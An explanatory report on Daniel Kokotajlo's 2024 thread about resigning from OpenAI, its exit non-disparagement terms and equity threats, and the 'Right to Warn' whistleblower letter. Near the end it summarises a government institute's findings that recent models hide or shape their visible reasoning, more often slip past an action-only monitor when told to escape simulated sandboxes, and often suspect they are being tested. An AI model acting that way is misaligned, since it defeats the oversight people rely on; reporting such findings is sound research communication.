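# Daniel Kokotajlo's June 2024 X thread and the "Right to Warn" letter

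## Who is Daniel Kokotajlo, and what does his thread say?

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI researcher and forecaster who worked from 2022 to April 2024 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On June 4, 2024, he posted a thread of 15 messages on the social network X, explaining why he had resigned and why he had refused to sign the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. The same day, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking AI companies to protect employees who speak about risks. The letter is addressed to all the leading AI companies and does not discuss Kokotajlo's case.

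### Career and forecasts

Kokotajlo, who was 31 when he posted the thread, came to AI from philosophy. He earned a bachelor's degree at Notre Dame in 2014 and began a doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He left the doctorate for AI Impacts, a group that studies how fast AI is likely to advance, and then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that works on worst-case outcomes from AI. He lists this background on his profile at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. OpenAI hired him in 2022 as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development that it published in April 2025.

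In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, that he saw a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent.

By then he had held short timelines for some years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects his past statements and gives his median, the date by which he thought AGI as likely as not. His median was roughly 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November, 2029 in 2021, and 2027 from December 2022 until early 2025. The early figures are rough, because the 2050 median is reconstructed from a different forecast and the November 2020 one concerned a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself. Still, most of the shortening came before OpenAI hired him, so access to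 the company's secrets cannot explain much of his alarm about the pace of AI. By his own account, his opinion of the company changed while he worked there.

His median later moved to about 2030 and then became earlier again. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave November 2027 as his median for an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. In his latest published forecast, on November 27, 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026).

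### Four terms

Kokotajlo's thread defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Times used a slightly different definition, a computer program that can do anything a human can, and forecasters use others. OpenAI had not built AGI by any of these definitions in 2024, so his complaint was about how the company would handle a future system, which he judged from how it handled its existing ones.

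Equity is a stake in the company, which technology firms commonly give their staff as part of their pay. It vests over time, meaning that the employee permanently earns it in portions. Someone who resigns loses the unvested portion and ordinarily keeps the rest. At OpenAI in 2024, equity took the form of profit participation units, and for many employees these made up more of their pay than salary did. Holders could sell the units only at sales that the company arranged, so anyone whom OpenAI shut out of those sales would have had no way to turn their units into cash.

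A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even using public information. A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a promise not to disclose the company's non-public information, and employees usually sign it when they join. A former researcher who argues from newspaper reports that OpenAI spends too little on safety breaks the non-disparagement clause but not the confidentiality agreement. Publishing flattering results from an unreleased model breaks only the confidentiality agreement.

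LessWrong users were already discussing the difference between confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements before the thread appeared. The user simeon_c had started the discussion by suggesting that funders compensate Kokotajlo for refusing to sign. One participant, who had signed at least three OpenAI confidentiality agreements for short visits and contract work, thought such agreements were reasonable because they leave a person free to discuss whatever he learned elsewhere. He thought secret non-disparagement agreements were much worse, because outsiders may take a person's silence about a company as a good sign. Another participant replied that the distinction is less clear in practice, because people who have signed a broad confidentiality agreement and are unsure what it covers tend to say almost nothing about the company.

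OpenAI's exit paperwork combined both kinds of promise. Vox, the news site that broke the story, reported that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that a former employee would breach the agreement just by acknowledging it existed. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this passage on his blog. The link to vested equity was also unusual. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion at first assumed that Kokotajlo must mean unvested equity, because companies normally offer some extra severance pay in return for a signature, but later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

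### From April to June 2024

The thread came at the end of seven weeks or so of departures and disclosures at OpenAI.

- In April, Kokotajlo resigned. He wrote to his team that "the world isn't ready, and we aren't ready", and that he feared the company was rushing forward regardless.
- On May 14, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team with him, left too. That team worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) read Sutskever's statement as suggesting that safety was not his reason.
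- On May 17, Leike gave the opposite explanation in a thread of his own, writing that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team, according to Fortune (2024), and Vox published its first report on the exit paperwork.
- On May 18, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never enforced the equity provision and that he had not known of it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.
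- On May 22, Vox published leaked exit documents. OpenAI's reply, which Pixel Envy summarised in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, was that it was changing its paperwork and releasing former employees from the more severe obligations.
- On June 4, the Times article, the thread and the letter all appeared. Neither Sutskever nor Leike signed the letter.

### Posts 1 and 2: why he joined and why he left

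*OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a blog post on the affair, reproduces the thread in full. In the first post, Kokotajlo says he resigned in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly in its attempt to build AGI. In the second, he says he joined in the hope that the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems grew more capable, but "OpenAI never made this pivot". He adds that people began to resign when they realised this, and that he was neither the first nor the last.

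Kokotajlo complains that something he hoped for did not happen, but he does not claim here that OpenAI broke a promise. He does not say how much the company spent on safety research or how much would have been enough, so readers cannot check his claim from the thread alone. He also attributes a motive to colleagues without naming any of them. Leike's public statement fits that description, but Sutskever's does not obviously fit it.

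Kokotajlo has since given a second reason for resigning. He told a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that he left partly because he had lost confidence and partly so that he could speak more freely about the industry (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). In the thread, he mentions freedom to speak only as his reason for not signing.

### Posts 3 to 5: the paperwork

Kokotajlo writes that when he left, OpenAI asked him to sign paperwork with a non-disparagement clause that would have stopped him from saying anything critical of the company. He understood from the documents and his communications with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. The fourth post refers readers to Vox's story, which shows some of the documents and emails.

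In the fifth post, he writes that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and concluded that his freedom to speak up in the future mattered more than the equity, which he valued at roughly $1.7 million. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. The company accepted this, and they parted ways.

In these posts, Kokotajlo describes a threat but does not write that OpenAI carried it out. He also doesn't mention that he had confirmed in May that he still held the equity. He gives two reasons for refusing: he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and he thought it was wrong for the company to ask anyone to give up that freedom. He had written on LessWrong that he wanted to retain the ability to criticise OpenAI but was not yet sure what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit.

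### Posts 6 to 10: poorly understood and barely overseen

In the sixth post, Kokotajlo turns from his own case to AI in general. He writes that the systems companies like OpenAI are building could do enormous good, but that without care they could be destabilising in the short term and catastrophic in the long term.

In the seventh post, Kokotajlo explains why care is difficult. These systems "are not ordinary software" but artificial neural networks that learn from massive amounts of data. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program and can read them later. Training a neural network instead adjusts a huge number of internal values until the outputs improve, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. Kokotajlo names three relevant fields of research: interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend) and control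 (preventing harm even from a system whose aims have gone wrong). He says the literature in all three is growing fast but the fields are still in their infancy. In the eighth post, he concludes that much remains unknown about how these systems work and whether they will stay aligned with human interests as they approach and possibly pass human intelligence in every area. He still held this view in his Senate testimony, where he called the science of aligning AI agents very new and said it resembled psychology more than engineering.

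In the ninth post, he says there is "little to no" oversight. He argues that society relies on the companies to govern themselves, even as profit and excitement push them to "move fast and break things", an old Silicon Valley motto. In the tenth, he connects this to the exit paperwork, saying it is dangerous to silence researchers or make them afraid of retaliation when they are "some of the only people in a position to warn the public".

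This is the thread's central argument, and it makes the dispute a matter of public safety, not just pay. If a regulator could inspect the systems, or outside scientists could measure the danger, a gag on former employees would still be unfair to them but would harm everyone else much less. The argument therefore depends heavily on the ninth post and rather little on Kokotajlo's own forecasts. He leaves those forecasts out of the thread, including the year 2027 and the 70 percent figure. A reader who thinks catastrophe unlikely could still accept that the people who know most about a poorly understood technology should be free to criticise the firms that build it.

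### Posts 11 to 15: OpenAI's change of policy, and the letter

In the eleventh post, which is one sentence long, Kokotajlo applauds OpenAI for promising to change its policies. Mowshowitz doubted that the company had promised that much, because he understood it to have said only that it did not intend to enforce the old agreements. The Times reported a firmer commitment, saying that OpenAI would remove the clauses from its standard paperwork and release former employees from theirs.

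The twelfth post is the harshest. Kokotajlo finds it concerning that OpenAI used "these intimidation tactics" for so long and corrected course only under public pressure. He is also concerned that leaders who signed off on the policies now claim not to have known about them. He names no one and does not call anyone a liar, though Altman had said less than three weeks earlier that he had not known.

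In the thirteenth post, he writes that "we owe it to the public", who will bear the brunt of the dangers, to do better. He accepts that reasonable people can disagree about whether AGI will come soon, but putting so few resources into preparing for it seems foolish to him.

In the fourteenth post, Kokotajlo introduces the letter, in which he says "some of us who recently resigned from OpenAI" are asking AI companies for a broader commitment to transparency. The signatories also included four current OpenAI employees, who signed anonymously, and one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind, who signed by name. Kokotajlo writes about missing oversight in the thread but asks nothing of governments there. He did tell the Times the same day that AI needed a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure". In the last post, he sends his former colleagues love and respect,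 hopes they will keep pushing for transparency from the inside, and invites their questions and criticisms.

### What he left out

Kokotajlo does not name an unsafe product, or a particular decision about one, in the 15 posts, and he discloses no confidential information. He told the Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", but he does not mention this in the thread. Casey Newton noticed the same lack of specifics in the wider campaign. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published that day, he counted one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the Times article, about a Microsoft test of its Bing search engine, which Microsoft denied. Newton suggested that the agreements employees had signed might explain why the charges felt thin.

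That explanation is at least possible for Kokotajlo. He avoided the non-disparagement clause by refusing to sign the exit paperwork, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. "I'm still not completely free to speak", he wrote in the simeon_c discussion, adding that he had taken on no further obligations when he left. He could therefore say that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly, but he could not freely publish internal evidence for it. Outsiders cannot tell whether he was withholding such evidence or had none.

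## How far does other evidence support his account of OpenAI?

### The exit agreement

The exit paperwork is the best-documented part of Kokotajlo's account because former employees leaked it to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on May 17, Piper (2024) reported that departing employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, or if they signed it and later broke it. Her second report, on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of documents and reproduced the main ones.

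OpenAI's equity documents required anyone leaving to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, so even an employee who read the terms closely might have expected nothing worse. But the long contract OpenAI gave departing employees also contained the non-disparagement clause, the secrecy clause, a non-solicitation clause (which usually bars people from recruiting their old colleagues) and a broad promise not to "interfere" with the company.

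In return, the employee kept equity that had already vested. That is legally awkward for OpenAI, since a contract normally requires each side to give something. Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and later founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has written that, based on more recent legal advice, she thinks the whole agreement is unlikely to be enforceable. But a departing employee with most of their wealth at stake had to decide whether to sign before any court could rule on it.

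In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees also had only seven days to accept the offer, although the underlying documents allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and OpenAI refused. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told by email that not signing could affect their equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

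Most people signed. When one person hired a lawyer instead, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his units and threatened to bar him from future sales of them unless he signed, which would have had much the same effect. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. That statement did not address how much they could sell, and CNBC reported that in at least two sales former employees could sell no more than $2 million of units, while current staff could sell up to $10 million.

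Kokotajlo's description of the paperwork is therefore accurate, and if anything understated. He mentions the clause and the 60 days, but not the seven-day offers, the secrecy or the control over sales.

### What happened to his equity

Kokotajlo valued his units at roughly $1.7 million, and TIME later put them at about $2 million. He had said in simeon_c's LessWrong discussion that the equity was probably about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and when a user asked, he clarified that this net worth included the equity. By his rough figures, refusing to sign would have left the family with about $300,000 instead of $2 million.

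Kokotajlo kept his equity. Piper initially reported that he had to surrender it, and he believed this too when he wrote about "the equity I gave up". OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

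The documents prove that OpenAI threatened to cancel equity. No public evidence contradicts its statement that it never carried out the threat, but this is limited reassurance, because nearly everyone gave in and OpenAI rarely had a reason to carry it out. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have canceled Kokotajlo's equity if Vox had published nothing. If his 60 days began when he left in April, they ended on May 31 at the earliest, and by then OpenAI had publicly promised to leave vested equity alone.

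### Who signed the documents, and who knew

Altman wrote in his May 18 apology that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees in a message that Vox also obtained that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me", he wrote.

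Three sets of signatures make these statements hard to accept as they stand:

- Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed a termination letter that told the employee in plain language to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the restrictive agreement itself.
- Altman signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, on April 10, 2023. They contain the 60-day rule, a power to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero, and complete discretion over who may sell.

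Altman's signature proves that he approved the clauses but not that he remembered or understood them, because chief executives sign long documents drafted by their lawyers and some do not read them. Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that Altman did know about the clauses, which goes slightly beyond this evidence. Kwon's position is weaker because the sentence about losing units was in a short letter to a departing colleague, not deep in a company's founding papers. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge.

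Kokotajlo complained that leaders who "signed off on" the policies claimed not to know about them. The documents and the apologies together establish that this happened, but the leak doesn't show whether anyone was lying.

### Did OpenAI change only under public pressure?

Altman disputed this part of the account before Kokotajlo posted his thread. On May 18, a day after Piper's first article, he wrote that the team had already been fixing the standard paperwork "over the past month or so", which would put the start in mid-April. Kwon's message gives a similar date.

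OpenAI may well have been redrafting the standard form, but the changes had not reached departing employees, since an agreement with the old terms, signed by Lightcap, is dated April 29. A new form would also have done nothing for those who had already signed the old one. On May 18 Altman said only that worried former employees could contact him. OpenAI did not promise to seek them all out and release them until May 22, in a statement to Vox as Vox published the leaked documents. So Kokotajlo is right about the release, which mattered most to former staff. His "only" is too strong if it also covers the internal redrafting, which OpenAI says began before the first article, though outsiders can't date it. His own refusal in April may have prompted the redrafting, but that would have been private pressure.

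How much OpenAI then gave up depends on the wording of the emails it sent. Releasing someone from a clause ends the obligation, while saying that the company "does not intend to enforce" it leaves the obligation in place and describes only current plans, which may change. Former employees received both versions. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before it gave staff equity, was told that the company "is releasing" him from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision. William Saunders, who left in February 2024 and signed the letter, quoted an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Barnes received both kinds of wording, and pointed out that her original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both parties, a requirement that an email from OpenAI alone does not meet.

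The email Schlatter received freed him to criticise OpenAI but did not mention the secrecy clause, so he was unsure whether he could tell anyone that he had been freed, and he wrote to the company for permission. The release also excluded people whose non-disparagement promises were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had promised not to criticise them either. Piper believed that this group included Sutskever.

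In practice, OpenAI's retreat was broad. Piper had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the emails went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Mowshowitz's doubts about the word "promising" in Kokotajlo's eleventh post were reasonable given the weaker emails, but OpenAI's public statement said "releasing".

### The shift to safety that he was waiting for

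Whether OpenAI failed to invest in safety is much harder to establish than what its contracts said. Kokotajlo's most direct evidence is his account of a 2023 conversation with Altman. He told the New York Times, in the story that the NZ Herald reprinted, that he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" by spending more time and resources guarding against risks and less on improving the models. He said Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed. No other account of the conversation is public.

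Leike's resignation posts carry more weight, because he ran the team that the shift should have benefited. Besides the line about shiny products, he wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed for research. Fortune (2024) found five people familiar with the team's work who backed him up. Altman did not argue; according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, he thanked Leike and said that OpenAI needed to do more work on safety, without elaborating.

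In July 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged its new superalignment team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured up to then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI never delivered that compute and that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave figures in the New Yorker in April 2026, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it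 was saving better hardware for profitable work.

The two percentages are not quite comparable. The pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, while the 1 to 2 percent appears to be a share of everything it had at the time, a total that was growing. Still, that total would have had to grow tenfold before 2 percent of it matched the pledge. OpenAI could also say that it had four years to deliver and that less than one had passed, but in May 2024 it dissolved the team that was the obvious recipient. It said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. There is a case for that, since safety researchers who work apart from the people building the models may have little influence on them. Even Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough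 priority.

Later events mostly support his account. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. Besides Sutskever and Leike, the article names eight people who had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder. People leave for many reasons, so the count is better evidence that OpenAI lost expertise than of why people left. In October Fortune (2024) reported that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch that May, and that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team and reassigning its staff.

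OpenAI replied to Kokotajlo and the other signatories that it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. It had announced a new safety and security committee the week before. Rosie Campbell, a critic of the company who had worked on its AGI Readiness team, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but Musk's case was about whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission for private gain, so the verdict does not vindicate its safety work.

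On this evidence, OpenAI announced one large shift of resources towards safety and did not carry it out. Kokotajlo's broader claim, that the company never made the shift he had hoped for, is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI has not published its total spending on safety.

### Bing in India

Kokotajlo also told the Times that in 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board whose job was to review new models before their public release. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

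Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied to the Times that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft had also written in a description of its safety policies that GPT-4 went through the joint review. Semafor noted in February 2023 that the company did not at first reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India.

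Microsoft later reversed the denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The New Yorker's article supports the rest of the allegation, reporting that the test went ahead without the required safety review and that OpenAI's directors were not told. The article says Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it from an employee as she left a meeting at which Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the breach "was kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch lists the breach among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in 2023.

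Kokotajlo heard the story second-hand, but he appears to have been right. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, so Microsoft bears much of the blame. Kokotajlo's complaint about OpenAI is that a safeguard it had helped to set up failed and nobody did much about it, and Hilton's remark supports that.

### Were the charges thin?

Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that the charges felt thin. At the time, Microsoft's denial still stood, and the one specific complaint he could find looked doubtful. He also objected more generally that people who sign such letters fail to connect their worries to their companies' products and decisions, and have "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like in practice".

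Confidentiality answers the first half of that objection fairly well, because in May OpenAI freed former staff to criticise the company but not to disclose inside details. The superalignment team's share of compute and the nine days for testing GPT-4o came out later, mostly from anonymous sources. But confidentiality did not prevent all disclosure, since Leike complained about compute under his own name and Kokotajlo told the Times about Bing.

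It does not answer the second half. Kokotajlo could have said what share of its resources an AI developer should spend on safety, or which test results should delay a launch, without using any company secrets. He did not set such a standard in the thread for readers to judge OpenAI against.

### Is alignment research still in its infancy?

Kokotajlo's underlying scientific point, that nobody can reliably tell whether AI systems will stay aligned as they become more capable, still holds. It is the claim in the thread most likely to have aged, because AI has advanced enormously since June 2024 and the companies now have far more experience of testing it, and "infancy" may undersell a field that has grown a good deal. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the most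 advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check it for signs of trouble. The institute found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases, which makes good behaviour in such tests harder to interpret. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

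## What does the letter ask of AI companies, and is the request sound?

### Who signed

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic, another AI company. The six anonymous signatories were two former OpenAI employees and all four current ones. Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in a story reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the current employees feared retaliation.

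Computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Hinton and Bengio did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and Russell co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

Nanda signed for different reasons than Kokotajlo. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nanda said he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI must prove that it deserves public trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Still, 11 of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI, so the list is poor evidence of how employees elsewhere felt. Those 11 were also a small fraction of OpenAI's staff.

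### The argument

The signatories argue in five steps:

1. AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are.
2. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and unusual forms of corporate governance do not change this.
3. They have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.
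4. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable.
5. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone but the company, and ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough because it focuses on illegal acts.

They conclude that the companies should promise not to silence or punish people who raise concerns about risk.

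The claim about weak obligations was accurate for the United States in June 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Department of Commerce about their development and safety-testing plans but, as TIME noted, did not require them to make those disclosures public. The signatories give no example of corporate governance failing, though OpenAI was an obvious one. Its board fired Altman in November 2023, and within days he was reinstated and the board's membership was changing.

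The letter argues that companies can't be relied on to volunteer information, but if so, it is not obvious why they would keep a voluntary promise not to retaliate against critics. Multiple experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) wanted regulations to require whistleblower protection, for this reason or a similar one. Several doubted that even legal protection works well, given how often employers in other industries have retaliated anyway.

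The signatories have a partial answer, since some of these promises are easier to check than promises about safety. Anyone who leaves a company can see whether its exit papers forbid criticism. The signatories also did not expect promises to be enough. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders called the four commitments "principles, not laws" and said they point to where both company policy and the law should go. In September 2024, he asked a Senate subcommittee for legal protection and a clear point of contact for insiders (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

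### The gap in the law

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had earlier represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, advised the group for free. He had offered Kokotajlo his help after Vox's story on the exit paperwork, and Kokotajlo passed his name to others. About a week after the letter appeared, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees and was considering litigation and legislation.

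Lessig told the Times that traditional whistleblower protections typically apply to reports of illegal activity, but employees of AI companies need to be able to discuss dangers that break no law. He called employees "an important line of safety defence" and made the same case in an opinion article for CNN. Mowshowitz inferred from Lessig's argument that a safety regulation can be useful even if the government struggles to enforce it, because it gives employees a violation they may lawfully report.

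American law supports Lessig's point. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even where nobody has broken a law, but this rule does not cover private companies, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Private employees depend on laws written for particular industries or kinds of wrongdoing, and on state laws, most of which protect only reports of legal violations. For staff at the leading AI companies, the most important was California's general whistleblower statute, which has the same limit, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Railroad workers, by contrast, have specific protection when they report hazardous safety conditions. People who report securities fraud can earn a reward, and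 the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), published the month after the letter, makes the stronger claim that AI company employees had no whistleblower protections at all. That goes too far, because an engineer in California who reported a crime would have had some protection. The paper also points out that the US government had no clear office to receive reports about dangerous AI capabilities, so an employee willing to take the legal risk might still not have known whom to contact.

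Contracts widened the gap. Bullock and Arnold think a court might well refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even if the company would lose. Lessig also argued that California treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot make conditional on signing a non-disparagement agreement. If he is right, OpenAI's threat to cancel equity was unlawful. That would protect a former employee's equity, but it would not allow anyone to disclose confidential information.

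### The four principles

The four principles differ in what employees could disclose and to whom. The letter does not state these differences explicitly, so the table uses the interpretation in Saunders's commentary.

| Principle | What employees could share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Public information and personal opinion | Anyone |
| 2. An anonymous channel | Any confidential information relevant to the concern | The board, regulators and an independent body |
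| 3. A culture of open criticism | Relevant confidential information, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | Anyone |
| 4. No retaliation if the channel fails or does not exist | Any relevant confidential information, but no more than necessary | The public |

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns", and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" would also cover a ban on selling units, which OpenAI had threatened. Because the principle covers only risk-related criticism, a company could keep a non-disparagement clause for complaints about pay or harassment.

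The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" channel, presumably one where employees can check for themselves that the company cannot identify them. Saunders imagines a report that goes simultaneously to every director, to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. That body would keep the details confidential but could announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. His example of a bad channel is a phone line to a single director who can tell who is calling and has reason to keep embarrassing news quiet.

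OpenAI told the Times that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline, but nothing in that description suggests that reports reached anyone outside the company, as the signatories wanted. Saunders told TIME that this mattered at OpenAI in particular because Altman sat on both the board and the new safety committee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the superalignment team, says he received a formal warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the directors after a serious incident. He says the company later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. If his version is right, an anonymous channel might have saved his job, although in a small team the content of a memo can reveal its author.

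The third principle is about culture as well as rules. Saunders complains that companies can define confidential information as everything they have not published, so an employee could not even reveal that managers openly say they don't care whether their system makes fair decisions. He suggests that a company might encourage staff to post monthly about their safety work, "warts and all", without quietly reprimanding those who post bad news. His own Senate testimony disclosed a security problem without giving away any technology. He said that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

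The fourth principle is a promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accept that employees should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one exists, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. Until such a channel exists, employees "should retain their freedom" to go to the public.

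This gives a company a reason to build the channel, because the channel gives it a chance to deal with a concern before reporters hear of it. According to Mowshowitz, Saunders and Ziegler both reason that companies probably won't create a procedure people actually use unless they face some consequence for failing to do so. But the incentive affects only a company that has accepted the fourth principle, since one that ignores the letter can go without a channel and still sue anyone who talks.

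### A hypothetical case

Suppose an AI company publicly promises to spend two weeks testing whether each new model could help carry out cyberattacks. An engineer then discovers that managers stopped the latest test after three days and released the model on schedule. No law required the test. Hilton gave a similar example, saying that teams carrying out OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for testing dangerous capabilities, may have little recourse if they aren't given enough time to finish.

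Under ordinary law in 2024, the engineer could complain to her manager. If she told a government agency or a reporter, California's statute probably would not protect her, because she would not be reporting a violation of the law. The company could fire her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Her position might be better if the company had lied about the test, because a creative prosecutor could perhaps argue that the lie was illegal, but she would be risking her career on that argument.

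If the company follows the letter and its reporting channel works, she reports anonymously to the board, a regulator and the independent body. The company might finish the test, or show that three days had produced enough data. Saunders suggests giving it 30 days to explain how it will address the concern. If it does not reply, she can tell a reporter that the test lasted three days instead of two weeks, but not how the test worked. The company has promised not to retaliate.

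Under the letter, if the company has no channel, she can go to the reporter immediately, but she still has a duty to disclose no more than she needs to.

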